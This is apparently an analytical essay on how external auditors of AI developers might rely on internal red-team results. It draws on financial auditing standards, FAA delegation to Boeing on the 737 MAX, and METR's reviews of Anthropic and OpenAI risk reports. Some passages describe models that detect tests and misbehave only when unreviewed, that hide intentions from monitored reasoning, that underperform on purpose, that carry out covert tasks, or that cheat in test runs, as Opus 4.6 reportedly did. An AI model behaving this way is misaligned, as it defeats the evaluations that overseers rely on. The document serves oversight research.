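Suppose the probability that the red team's work is sound starts at 50%, and the team takes the test with planted weaknesses. If a team whose work was sound would pass 90% of the time, and one whose work was unsound would pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 82%. The auditor then needs to run 124 attacks instead of 225. Running 9,000 more internal attacks instead of the test would not have reduced the number the auditor needs.

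Next, the auditor regrades a sample of transcripts, compares the recorded filter settings with the deployment records, and finds no discrepancies. If the auditor would find none 95% of the time when the work is sound and 30% of the time when it is unsound, the probability that the work is sound rises to 93%, and the auditor needs to run only 22 attacks.

The saving depends heavily on the 30% figure, the assumed chance that unsound work would still produce a clean result. That figure would be reasonable if the auditor is mainly worried about careless scoring or the wrong model version, because checks of the records usually catch those. If the main worry is a technique that the team never tried, unsound work would be nearly as likely as sound work to produce a clean result, with a chance of perhaps 80%. The same checks would then raise the probability that the work is sound only from 82% to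 84%, and the auditor would still need 110 attacks. Before repeating any of the team's work, the auditor should ask which faults this could reveal.

These savings also depend on each new piece of evidence being independent of the last. A team might both pass the planted-weakness test and keep tidy records because it is careful and well rehearsed, in which case the auditor should give the second result less weight. The auditor in the running case also should not stop at 22 attacks, because it has treated the 1% claim as a significant risk.

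### Shared blind spots

The calculation so far assumes that if the internal team missed a failure, the auditor's own attacks would find it at its true rate. But the two teams may have a shared blind spot, where both miss the same failure for the same reason.

Shared test sets are the most obvious reason that an auditor and a red team miss the same failures. If the auditor draws its attacks from the red team's list of techniques, any technique missing from the list is missing from both tests. Shared tools have a similar effect. Two teams that generate attacks with the same model will tend to produce the same attacks, and if they score replies with the same grader, they will miss the same successful attacks. Third, the model under test may recognise a test and behave better than it does with real users. This would mislead a completely independent auditor as easily as the developer's staff.

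To see how much this matters, let *q* be the probability that, if the safeguards are bad, the failure lies where neither team can see it. All attacks by both teams then fail, whatever their number. In the remaining cases, the earlier calculation applies, so the auditor needs

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *L* × 0.99^*n* ≤ 1/19

| Probability of a shared blind spot | Auditor's attacks, no log | With log, soundness 50% | With log, soundness 90% |
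|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 293 | 225 | 64 |
| 2% | 339 | 270 | 110 |
| 5% | 586 | 517 | 357 |
| 10% | No number is enough | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A 5% chance of a shared blind spot doubles the work for an auditor without a log and multiplies it by more than five for an auditor who trusts the log at 90%. Once this chance, *q*, exceeds 1/19, or about 5.3%, the auditor can't reach the target. With *q* at 10%, the probability of the bad rate stays above about 9% even after a million clean attacks by each side. More external attacks can't remove doubt about a fault that both teams share, just as a longer log couldn't remove doubt about the red team.

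The problem is milder if the model recognises only some tests. Suppose the true success rate is 1% in ordinary use, but the model identifies 95% of the auditor's attacks as tests and refuses them. The auditor would see a success rate of 0.05%. In 293 attacks, it would have only about a 14% chance of seeing any success. To reach its 5% target, it would need about 5,900 attacks.

Kane and colleagues trained small models that acted in roughly this way, misbehaving only when unreviewed, and ten standard attacks did not expose them. A red team and an external auditor who both used those attacks would have agreed perfectly and both been wrong. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment does not show how likely it is in a commercial model, but it is a reason to set *q* above zero when a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

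An auditor can lower *q* by making its tests unlike the developer's. It can write its own list of techniques before reading the red team's, use a different attacking model, and have people score replies that the developer scored automatically. It can make its tests harder to recognize by sending attacks from an ordinary customer's account, mixed with typical customer requests. It can also compare the test results with confirmed cases of misuse after an earlier release. If users found successful attacks that both teams had missed, the auditor has direct evidence of a shared blind spot and should look for its cause before planning more tests.

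These steps reduce the savings from reliance. Reusing the red team's attack scripts and grader takes little work and is the right way to check whether the team recorded its results honestly. But the auditor should not count those reruns among the attacks that support the 1% claim. In the running case, the auditor might rerun 100 logged attacks to check the log and then run its 225 attacks with separate material.

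### How far to trust the numbers

The soundness probability is a judgment. A planted-weakness score can inform it, but no experiment measures it for a particular campaign. Two reasonable auditors might assign the same red team 50% and 90%, which would lead them to run 225 and 64 attacks respectively. An auditor working for a fixed fee has a financial reason to prefer fewer attacks, so it should write down its soundness probability and its reasons before calculating how many attacks that implies. For a dangerous capability, it should use the lower end of its probability range. Its report could include the probability so that readers who trust the red team less can recalculate the number of attacks.

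The prior odds are also a judgment. Without a log, an auditor who starts with a 20% probability of the bad rate needs 156 attacks, and one who starts with 80% needs 431. The assumption that the rate is either zero or 1% is cruder still, and it makes the method usable only while every attack fails. One successful attack would rule out zero and leave 1% as the only possibility, although a rate of 0.2% would also fit the result and would satisfy the developer's claim.

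Attacks are rarely the independent random draws that the formulas require. Suppose the auditor's 225 attacks consist of 45 different ideas, each worded five ways, and the five versions always succeed or fail together. The auditor then has only 45 independent draws. If the soundness probability is 50% and every attack fails, the auditor would believe the probability of the bad rate was 5% when it was about 24%.

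Real attackers favor techniques that they know work, rather than choosing at random. Suppose one technique makes up 0.5% of the defined set and always works, while everything else fails. The overall success rate is 0.5%, so the developer's claim is true, and an auditor could run 225 random attacks with about a one-in-three chance of never seeing the technique. If someone finds it after release and posts it online, attackers will switch to it and nearly all of them will succeed. To protect against this, the auditor has to search deliberately for the worst technique and report the result separately from the average.

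## What reliance has done in financial audits and aircraft certification

An auditor who estimates how likely a red team's work is to be sound is partly guessing, because nobody has yet followed many AI audits to see how reliance turned out. Other fields have a longer record. Financial auditors have used internal auditors' work for decades, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do part of its safety checking for more than 50 years. Most of the research on auditing covers how auditors decide whether to rely on internal work and how this affects their workload. Aviation has the better-documented failure, the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

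### How auditors decide, and what they save

In 2007 the PCAOB issued Auditing Standard No. 5, on audits of a company's internal controls over financial reporting. It let external auditors rely on internal auditors' work that met certain criteria. *A Summary of Research on External Auditor Reliance on the Internal Audit Function* (Bame-Aldred, Brandon and colleagues, 2013) reviews the existing studies with that standard in mind and proposes research questions to fill the gaps.

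Many studies of how auditors decide whether to rely on internal audit are experiments, in which auditors read about an imaginary internal audit function and state how far they would rely on it. *External auditor reliance on the work of the internal audit function*, by Al-Sukker, Ross and colleagues, reports 35 "fully crossed" experiments and nine interviews with senior auditors in Jordan, covering objectivity, competence and work performance. In a fully crossed design, every version of one factor appears with every version of the others, so three factors with two versions each would make eight cases. Researchers can then separate the effect of weak objectivity from that of weak competence, which is hard in real companies because the two may occur together.

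These experiments measure auditors' intentions, so they can show whether auditors respond to objectivity as ISA 610 expects, but not whether the resulting audits would catch more or fewer errors.

*Outsourcing the Internal Audit Function and Other Factors* (Wood and Prawitt, 2013) describes a disagreement over whether companies should pay an outside firm, often a large accounting firm, to do their internal audit. The firms claimed to be at least as good as in-house staff, while the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) preferred an in-house function. Both sides had a commercial or professional interest in the answer. An AI developer choosing between its own red team and a contractor will probably hear similar arguments from parties with similar interests.

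A study of real audits is more useful than an experiment for judging the effect on workload. *The Effect of an Internal Audit Function on Audit Effort* used working papers from one of the four largest accounting firms. After allowing for the risk of misstatement, it found that when reliance was high, external auditors moved work from the end of the financial year to earlier in the year. Greater reliance had no significant effect on the kind or amount of work they did.

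This is a smaller benefit than a company might hope for. Moving work out of the busiest season can help an accounting firm and might let the company publish its accounts sooner, but it doesn't cut the number of tests. The result comes from a single firm, so it doesn't rule out savings elsewhere.

Some companies went further and used direct assistance to lower the audit fee, since their internal auditors' time was cheaper than the external auditor's. Accountants called this a "managed audit". According to *A brief guide to working with other providers*, from the international accountancy body ACCA, the 2013 revision of ISA 610 significantly reduced the benefits of this arrangement. Part of the saving had therefore depended on help that the standard-setters later restricted.

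Researchers have published little on whether reliance makes audits better or worse. The question is hard to study because auditors rely most on internal functions they consider strong, and companies with strong internal functions probably make fewer errors anyway. If their accounts later prove accurate, the reason may be the company's own work rather than the audit. The same difficulty would arise with AI developers. A developer with an excellent red team probably has better safeguards, so a year without serious misuse would not show that its auditor had been right to use the red team's log.

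### What inspectors of auditors found

The PCAOB inspects the work of the accounting firms that audit listed companies. In 2010 its inspectors examined 309 audits that covered both a company's accounts and its internal controls. In about 46 of them (15%), the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the controls, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Warns of Deficiencies in Internal Control Audits*. Later inspections found similarly high levels of deficiencies, and the PCAOB responded in 2013 with Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11.

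Howard (2014), in *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting (Digest Summary)*, reported that the deficiencies in the alert included relying on other people's work in high-risk areas that required significant judgment, where auditors should rely on it least. The inspectors also found fault with how auditors evaluated and tested internal auditors' procedures and documented that testing.

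The 15% figure covers every cause, including badly chosen controls and weak tests of computer systems, so it does not measure how often reliance failed. Howard added that in 85% of the deficient audits, the firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the financial statements. That would be about 39 of the 309 audits, which suggests that weak work on controls often damaged the rest of the audit.

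An auditor that tests a control in September has to do further work, called roll-forward procedures, to establish that the control still operated in December. The alert also reports that inspectors found some firms did this work badly. This bears on the finding about timing, because the more work an auditor moves to earlier in the year, the more it depends on these procedures. An auditor of an AI developer would have the same problem if it tested a model in October and the developer changed a filter before the December release.

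More recent inspections have found problems with how auditors use information that the company produces, such as a list of sales from its own computer system. The PCAOB's staff published observations on the subject, and RSM, an accounting firm, listed the common deficiencies from inspectors' comments in 2021 and 2022. They included failures to test whether the information was complete and accurate. Using a company's sales report is different from relying on its internal auditors, but a red team's log is also information that the company produces. If trained accountants sometimes fail to check that a list of sales is complete, an auditor of an AI developer could easily make the same mistake with a list of attacks.

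### How Boeing's employees came to act for the FAA

Before airlines can fly a new model of aircraft, the FAA must find that its design meets safety rules and issue a type certificate. American law lets the agency delegate much of the work behind that finding. The fullest public account of how it did so for the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation, so it is partisan, but it draws on Boeing's internal records and on other official reviews that reached similar conclusions.

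The FAA created a programme in 2005, fully implemented in 2009, under which Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 of its own employees as "authorized representatives" to check designs and tests on the FAA's behalf. People in this role had previously dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA, but the new programme put Boeing managers and advisers between them and the agency's technical experts, partly to reduce the number of questions that reached the FAA.

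The FAA meant to delegate well-understood and low-risk work and keep anything novel or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). These included the safety documents for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which the FAA had at first kept for itself.

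MCAS was new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on just one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The FAA had few people to supervise this work. By one count, its Boeing office had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. There were about 62 Boeing representatives for each FAA engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work. An earlier review by the transportation department's inspector general found that the problems the FAA identified in such programmes were often minor, such as paperwork errors. An external auditor could make the same mistake by spending far more time on the format of a red team's log than on its threat model.

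### What the representatives knew and the FAA did not

The committee documented four cases in which Boeing's representatives did not pass important information to the FAA.

In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting's minutes, if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed. Boeing's lawyers later replied that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS, but the committee noted that this decision applied only to use inside the company.

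Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a condition the pilot found "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the representatives told the FAA.

In 2016 a representative questioned how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the concern, concluded that no requirement had been violated, and made minor adjustments. Another representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a nonworking light that was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. The representatives did not tell the FAA about either matter.

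Some of these omissions broke no rule, because the representatives often had no duty to report a concern, least of all one that their colleagues had considered and closed. This is a serious weakness in any system that reports only final results. A red team's log could accurately record all 1,000 attacks, none successful, while one tester's worry about a single fragile filter remained in an email thread. The external auditor should therefore ask for every concern that testers raised, including those the developer considers resolved, and read the reasons for closing each one.

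The FAA also lost track of design changes. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Either way, the FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash, so they had based their decision on an earlier version of MCAS than the one airlines flew.

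In 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General, which audits the US Department of Transportation and its agencies, reported that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Both could be true because the process did not require the most important information.

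### Pressure on the representatives, and on the FAA

In November 2016, at the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the committee the results. Two former heads of the 737 MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not see undue pressure as a significant issue.

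The whole programme was under schedule pressure. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and after the first flight Boeing gave the chief engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to schedule. He was not one of the representatives who checked the design for the FAA, but they too worked for a company that rewarded speed.

The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing on other safety issues, such as lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43% of respondents did not think the agency delegated certification work appropriately, although only a quarter of the staff replied. Similarly, even an objective internal red team is of little use if the external auditor's partners want to please the AI developer.

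Defenders of delegation can point out that American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than ten million flights a year, while the FAA delegated heavily. Regulators in other countries delegate too, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any official. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. That figure may not cover the same activities as Boeing's 87%, but a large delegated share was clearly normal.

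The record is good evidence that delegation can coexist with safe flying, but weaker evidence that delegation would be safe for a novel system, because most of those flights used well-understood designs. How much work the FAA delegated probably mattered less than which work it delegated. The FAA gave up its review of MCAS and so relied on Boeing for the part of the aircraft that most needed fresh judgment.

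### Taking the power away and giving it back

The FAA's best-known response was to take away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates. FlightGlobal reported that it did this for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in February 2022. This authority is separate from certifying a design, because an airworthiness certificate confirms only that a single aircraft is safe to operate, while a type certificate covers the design.

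This would have helped with the broken warning light, since those aircraft did not match their approved design, but it would not have caught MCAS, because an aircraft could match its design and still have the dangerous software. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took up a bill on certification itself in September 2020 (*Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup*, 2020), and Congress passed certification reforms that December.

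Pressure on Boeing's delegated staff proved harder to remove. In August 2021 the FAA wrote to Boeing that its culture appeared to hamper these employees "from communicating openly with the FAA" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). In a survey behind the letter, 35% of respondents, or about 11 people, described an environment that did not support independence. The FAA surveyed only 32 of about 1,400 people, according to American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing’s Safety Oversight*.

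Boeing repeated its own survey in 2019, with a 60% response rate, but did not release the full results. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* described annual surveys as one of several ways the FAA wanted staff to be able to voice concerns, along with reporting undue pressure directly. Five years after the second crash, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA still struggled to deal with allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's factories, and made 16 recommendations for better oversight of production.

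The FAA returned the power to issue airworthiness certificates to Boeing in stages. From September 29, 2025, Boeing could issue them for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025). Funk (2026) reported that Boeing and the agency had been making similar findings. On July 17, 2026, the FAA extended Boeing's authority to all aircraft of both types, citing eight months of data on production quality (FAA, 2026). Airways pointed out that the decision covers individual aircraft, not the approval of designs.

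An AI auditor could adapt the FAA's alternate weeks by taking turns with the developer's team to test comparable batches, then relying more on the team if the results continued to agree. The FAA started with a limited trial and collected data before it extended the authority, which is better than accepting a company's promise to improve.

Agreement between separate batches is weak evidence about rare failures, though. Suppose, in a made-up example, that FAA inspectors found a serious defect on 2% of aircraft and Boeing's inspectors caught only half as many. After 200 aircraft each, the FAA would find four defects on average and Boeing two, but by chance alone Boeing would report at least as many as the FAA about 27% of the time. The FAA would learn more if both sides inspected some of the same aircraft without seeing each other's results, because it would then see any defect that only one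 side caught. Boeing also knew in advance which weeks it would inspect, and its inspectors may have been unusually careful during the trial.

### How delegation differs from an auditor's reliance

The FAA let Boeing's staff do things on the 737 MAX that ISA 610 forbids, so the case is not a test of that standard.

| Question | FAA delegation to Boeing | Reliance under ISA 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence? | A Boeing employee, for delegated tasks | The external auditor, for every significant judgment |
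| Who handles new or high-risk work? | The FAA was meant to, but delegated some of it | The external auditor, apart from steps that need little judgment |
| Does the outsider repeat the work? | It makes a risk-based review | It must repeat some of it |
| Who remains responsible? | The FAA | The external auditor |
| What can the outsider do about missing evidence? | Refuse a certificate, take back a task or penalise the company | Qualify its opinion or decline to give one |

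Boeing's representatives made findings on the FAA's behalf, whereas an internal auditor's conclusion is evidence for the external auditor to weigh. ISA 610 would have required the external reviewer to examine MCAS directly because it was new, risky and hard to judge, so following the standard properly might have prevented the worst of the failure.

In other respects the FAA was better placed than a private auditor, because it had legal powers over Boeing and a permanent office devoted to the company. An auditor of an AI developer may have only a few weeks' access, under a contract the developer helped to write. If Boeing's employees could leave the FAA uninformed, a developer's staff could do the same to an auditor with weaker powers, even without meaning to deceive anyone.

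### What carries over to AI

Financial auditors work under conditions that took decades to build. Internal auditing is an organised profession, and the IIA alone has more than 245,000 members. The PCAOB inspects external auditors and publicises patterns of poor work. Red-teaming is not yet an organised profession, and none of the four layers in the White House accord inspects external auditors as the PCAOB does.

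A favourable result from financial auditing would therefore not transfer to AI unless developers and auditors created similar conditions. For example, a study might find that reliance cut the cost of financial audits by a tenth without lowering their quality. But the internal auditors in that study would have had training that red-teamers lack, and the external auditors would have known that an inspector might read their files. Without these conditions, reliance might still cut costs but also lower quality.

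The unfavourable results transfer more easily to AI audits. PCAOB inspectors found that firms relied on others' work where they should not have, even though the firms had detailed standards and faced inspection. AI auditors have less guidance and nobody checking their work, so they will probably make this mistake at least as often. Boeing's problems did not depend on anything specific to aircraft, so a schedule, a layer of managers and a late software change could have the same effects at an AI developer.

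In the running case, the auditor should list the tests it will do itself before the audit starts, and record a reason for each one it later hands to the developer. On the 737 MAX, the FAA's share of the tasks fell from 68% to 13% in about three years, perhaps without any single transfer looking alarming. The auditor should also require notice of every change made to the model or its safeguards after testing, and decide for itself which ones are important. Boeing's managers did not think to tell the right people at the FAA that MCAS had become more powerful.

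An anonymous survey of testers might reveal pressure, as Boeing's did, provided the auditor doesn't have to wait for a whistleblower to leak the results. In a red team of ten, the manager could guess who wrote what, so private interviews would probably work better.

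## What outside reviewers of AI developers have relied on

Reviews by outside research groups are so far the nearest thing to external audits of frontier developers' safety claims. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has published some of the most detailed ones. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023. OpenAI or Anthropic cooperated in 12, and METR carried out the other three, on Chinese models, without the developers' cooperation. METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access to their models and free usage. It would lose no fee by publishing a bad result, but the company could refuse to work with it again.

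METR usually explains which internal work it used, what it tested itself and what it accepted on the company's word, though it does not claim to follow ISA 610 and has described its arrangements with companies as pilots.

### Anthropic's reports on sabotage

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report describes itself as practice for possible future duties under Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic released two reviews with it, one by METR and one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

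METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the internal material Anthropic supplied, including an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of the internal review, samples of data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not reached a dangerous level of autonomy. METR had measured the models' abilities in separate work, but it did not describe rerunning any of Anthropic's tests. It considered testing the company's monitors (programs that watch what models do) on its own collection of examples of bad behaviour. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it dropped the idea because the examples differed too much from what the monitors were meant to detect.

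METR got much of its assurance by asking questions. It sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of statements to confirm, including that no training had aimed to silently reduce the model's dangerous abilities and that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose in a test. An outsider can hardly establish such facts by running more tests, because they determine whether the test results mean anything. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the answers, and got permission to interview Anthropic employees who had not yet seen them. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one employee and had noticed no substantial inconsistency.

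At least one of Anthropic's answers was too confident. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure may teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the reasoning that people read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found on review that the pressure might not have been negligible, and it revised parts of its report. METR had asked for more detail in only five areas, so the answers it did not follow up on could well contain similar mistakes.

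To judge how capable Opus 4 was, METR relied partly on Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown from one to the next. METR could not verify these estimates, and readers could not check METR's use of them because Anthropic removed them from the public report. METR disclosed both limitations and agreed that the risk of sabotage was low.

The Alignment Stress-Testing Team's review is the part of this case that most resembles the work of an internal audit function. METR read a draft but published no evaluation of the team's objectivity, competence or methods, and did not say how much weight it gave the draft. Under ISA 610, an external auditor would have to evaluate all three before using the team's review in place of any of its own work.

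METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and marked the criticisms it dropped or softened because of the replies. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had then given those a basic check. Partly for this reason, METR downgraded its criticism from significant to minor. The review describes what changed METR's mind, but readers cannot check it because the correspondence is private.

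Anthropic also told METR about faults in its experiments on whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, so METR became slightly less worried about that ability. But the faults also made METR slightly more inclined to expect uncaught faults in Anthropic's other experiments. An auditor who follows paragraph 25 of ISA 610 would reason the same way.

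METR also criticised Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees believed better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. If Anthropic followed up only with those five, the number of worrying answers could only fall. An auditor should ask for the first answers as well as the final ones, and for both scores when a red team has scored an attack twice.

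In this review METR also had its own test results. While measuring the models' abilities, it had found 19 test runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not tested the two in identical conditions. Opus 4.6 had also misbehaved in other ways that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and METR suspected there was more to find. The main benefit of direct testing is that it can reveal behaviour that the developer's tests missed and that its results therefore don't show.

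METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who has to report before a release will not have that evidence.

### OpenAI's answers, and its open-weight model

OpenAI had answered a similar checklist in the summer of 2025, when METR evaluated GPT-5. METR ran its own tests of the model and used AI to review the model's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that these results were not misleading. In the first Anthropic review, by contrast, the company's statements had largely replaced outside testing. METR's Lucas Sato said that the published version left out the details and exact wording of the checklist, and that no redaction affected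 the conclusions.

Financial auditors collect similar statements under ISA 580, another IAASB standard. Managers must confirm certain facts in writing, but their confirmation is never enough evidence on its own. An auditor of an AI developer should treat checklist answers the same way and tell readers which answers its conclusion depends on.

An error in such answers can carry over from one evaluation to the next. In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, with no risk-critical changes in architecture or training incentives. METR could measure the new model's abilities itself, but an outsider would normally learn about architecture and training from the developer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received updated answers from OpenAI. It could also test more for itself, because it had access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a "railfree" version, presumably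 one without the usual safeguards.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method for testing how much help with biological or cyber attacks a malicious user could get from gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download and retrain this open-weight model, so OpenAI had retrained it for the test. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from the same procedure on another model, o4-mini. It then met OpenAI's researchers. METR's account does not mention running any of the experiments itself.

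OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's table lists eight as adopted, perhaps because METR considered one of the nine only partly addressed.

METR asked for clear criteria for putting a model in OpenAI's "High" risk category. OpenAI first replied that it used a holistic process, and later said that it had set internal thresholds in advance. It shared neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. METR could therefore judge whether the tests were good, but not whether the model had passed them. The developer in the running case would create the same problem if it handed over all 1,000 transcripts but withheld the 1% figure.

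### Wider access in the autumn of 2026

In October 2026 three METR researchers reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. At the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said that they had used only that report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". Such a review can find gaps in an argument but cannot show that the facts in it are true, and readers who see the warning are unlikely to expect more.

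METR had much more information when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on staffing, computing power and the performance of unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, so it could not trace every figure to its source.

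METR used private data to check a number that the public could not. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR used figures in it to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate on that indicator, so an auditor who checked only whether it was true would have passed it, but METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

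This access also let METR disagree with Anthropic on substance, and METR is evidently willing to criticise a company that it needs for access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had been harsher about the February edition of the same section, finding in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February edition relied substantially on internal evidence that Anthropic had not published, including test suites and a staff survey.

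However, Anthropic redacted from public view most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in the 11-week study, to avoid helping rival developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is good practice for auditors because readers can at least tell how much of the argument is missing.

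METR has gained more control over its own text. During the March review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic could veto publication, and METR wanted to limit the company to redactions in future. Under the terms of the 11-week study, Anthropic could redact text, and METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic could still have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, whose engagement began before the company announced wider access for evaluators.

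Readers can also be misled by an outsider's own tests if they assume the tests cover more than they do. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with access for ten business days. Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary of this work before METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's own document about the model. METR warned that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Without that warning, a reader could easily have taken METR's involvement as confirmation that the model was below those thresholds.

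METR has also red-teamed the internal systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor AI agents.

### Developers and their critics on outside reviews

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents the companies under review, gave the developers' account of these reviews in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The paper describes practices that member companies use or have considered. The Forum sees outside assessment as something that can complement internal safety work but not replace it.

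The Forum describes three roles for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests, reviewing methods or examining the reasoning from results to conclusions. They can test the same claims with their own methods. They can supply extra staff or expertise, which helps the developer but gives the public little independent assurance. METR's work on gpt-oss was a methodology review under the Forum's definitions, and the Forum acknowledges that such a review cannot catch mistakes made while running the tests.

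When outsiders do repeat tests, the Forum expects them to concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. This saves money, but outsiders often depend on the developer's own tests to know how close a model is to a threshold. If those tests were too weak, the model would look comfortably safe, and outsiders would have less reason to repeat them. A log of 1,000 failed attacks is one such reassuring result, which is another reason for the auditor to include a random sample.

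The Forum also points out that repeating tests is expensive, that models' answers vary, and that some tests involve secrets a company cannot safely share. These limits are real, but they justify a narrower conclusion from the auditor rather than more confidence in results nobody repeated.

Brundage and colleagues were much more critical of current practice in January 2026. They judged that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that even the best assessments reached only the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels. Developers set terms in individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used private information. Three of the paper's many authors worked at METR, which does such reviews itself.

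The engagements with OpenAI and Anthropic largely support that judgment. OpenAI set the scope and timetable of the gpt-oss review, and its communications and legal staff had to approve what METR wrote about other models. METR's 11-week study is the best evidence that conditions can improve, though it covered one subject at one company.

The Forum and its critics disagree mainly about who should reach the conclusion. In the Forum's account, the developer does and may invite outsiders to strengthen it, whereas ISA 610 leaves the conclusion to the outside auditor and treats internal work as only part of the evidence. An auditor can accept the Forum's point that internal teams know their systems best and still insist on reaching the conclusion itself.

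### What the EU, California and New York require

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks in addition to testing it themselves, with two exceptions. A developer may go without outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been assessed, or if the developer searched early and found no one qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under either exception, internal tests may be the only ones. The code has no equivalent of ISA 610, so it leaves open how far an outside evaluator may use the developer's results.

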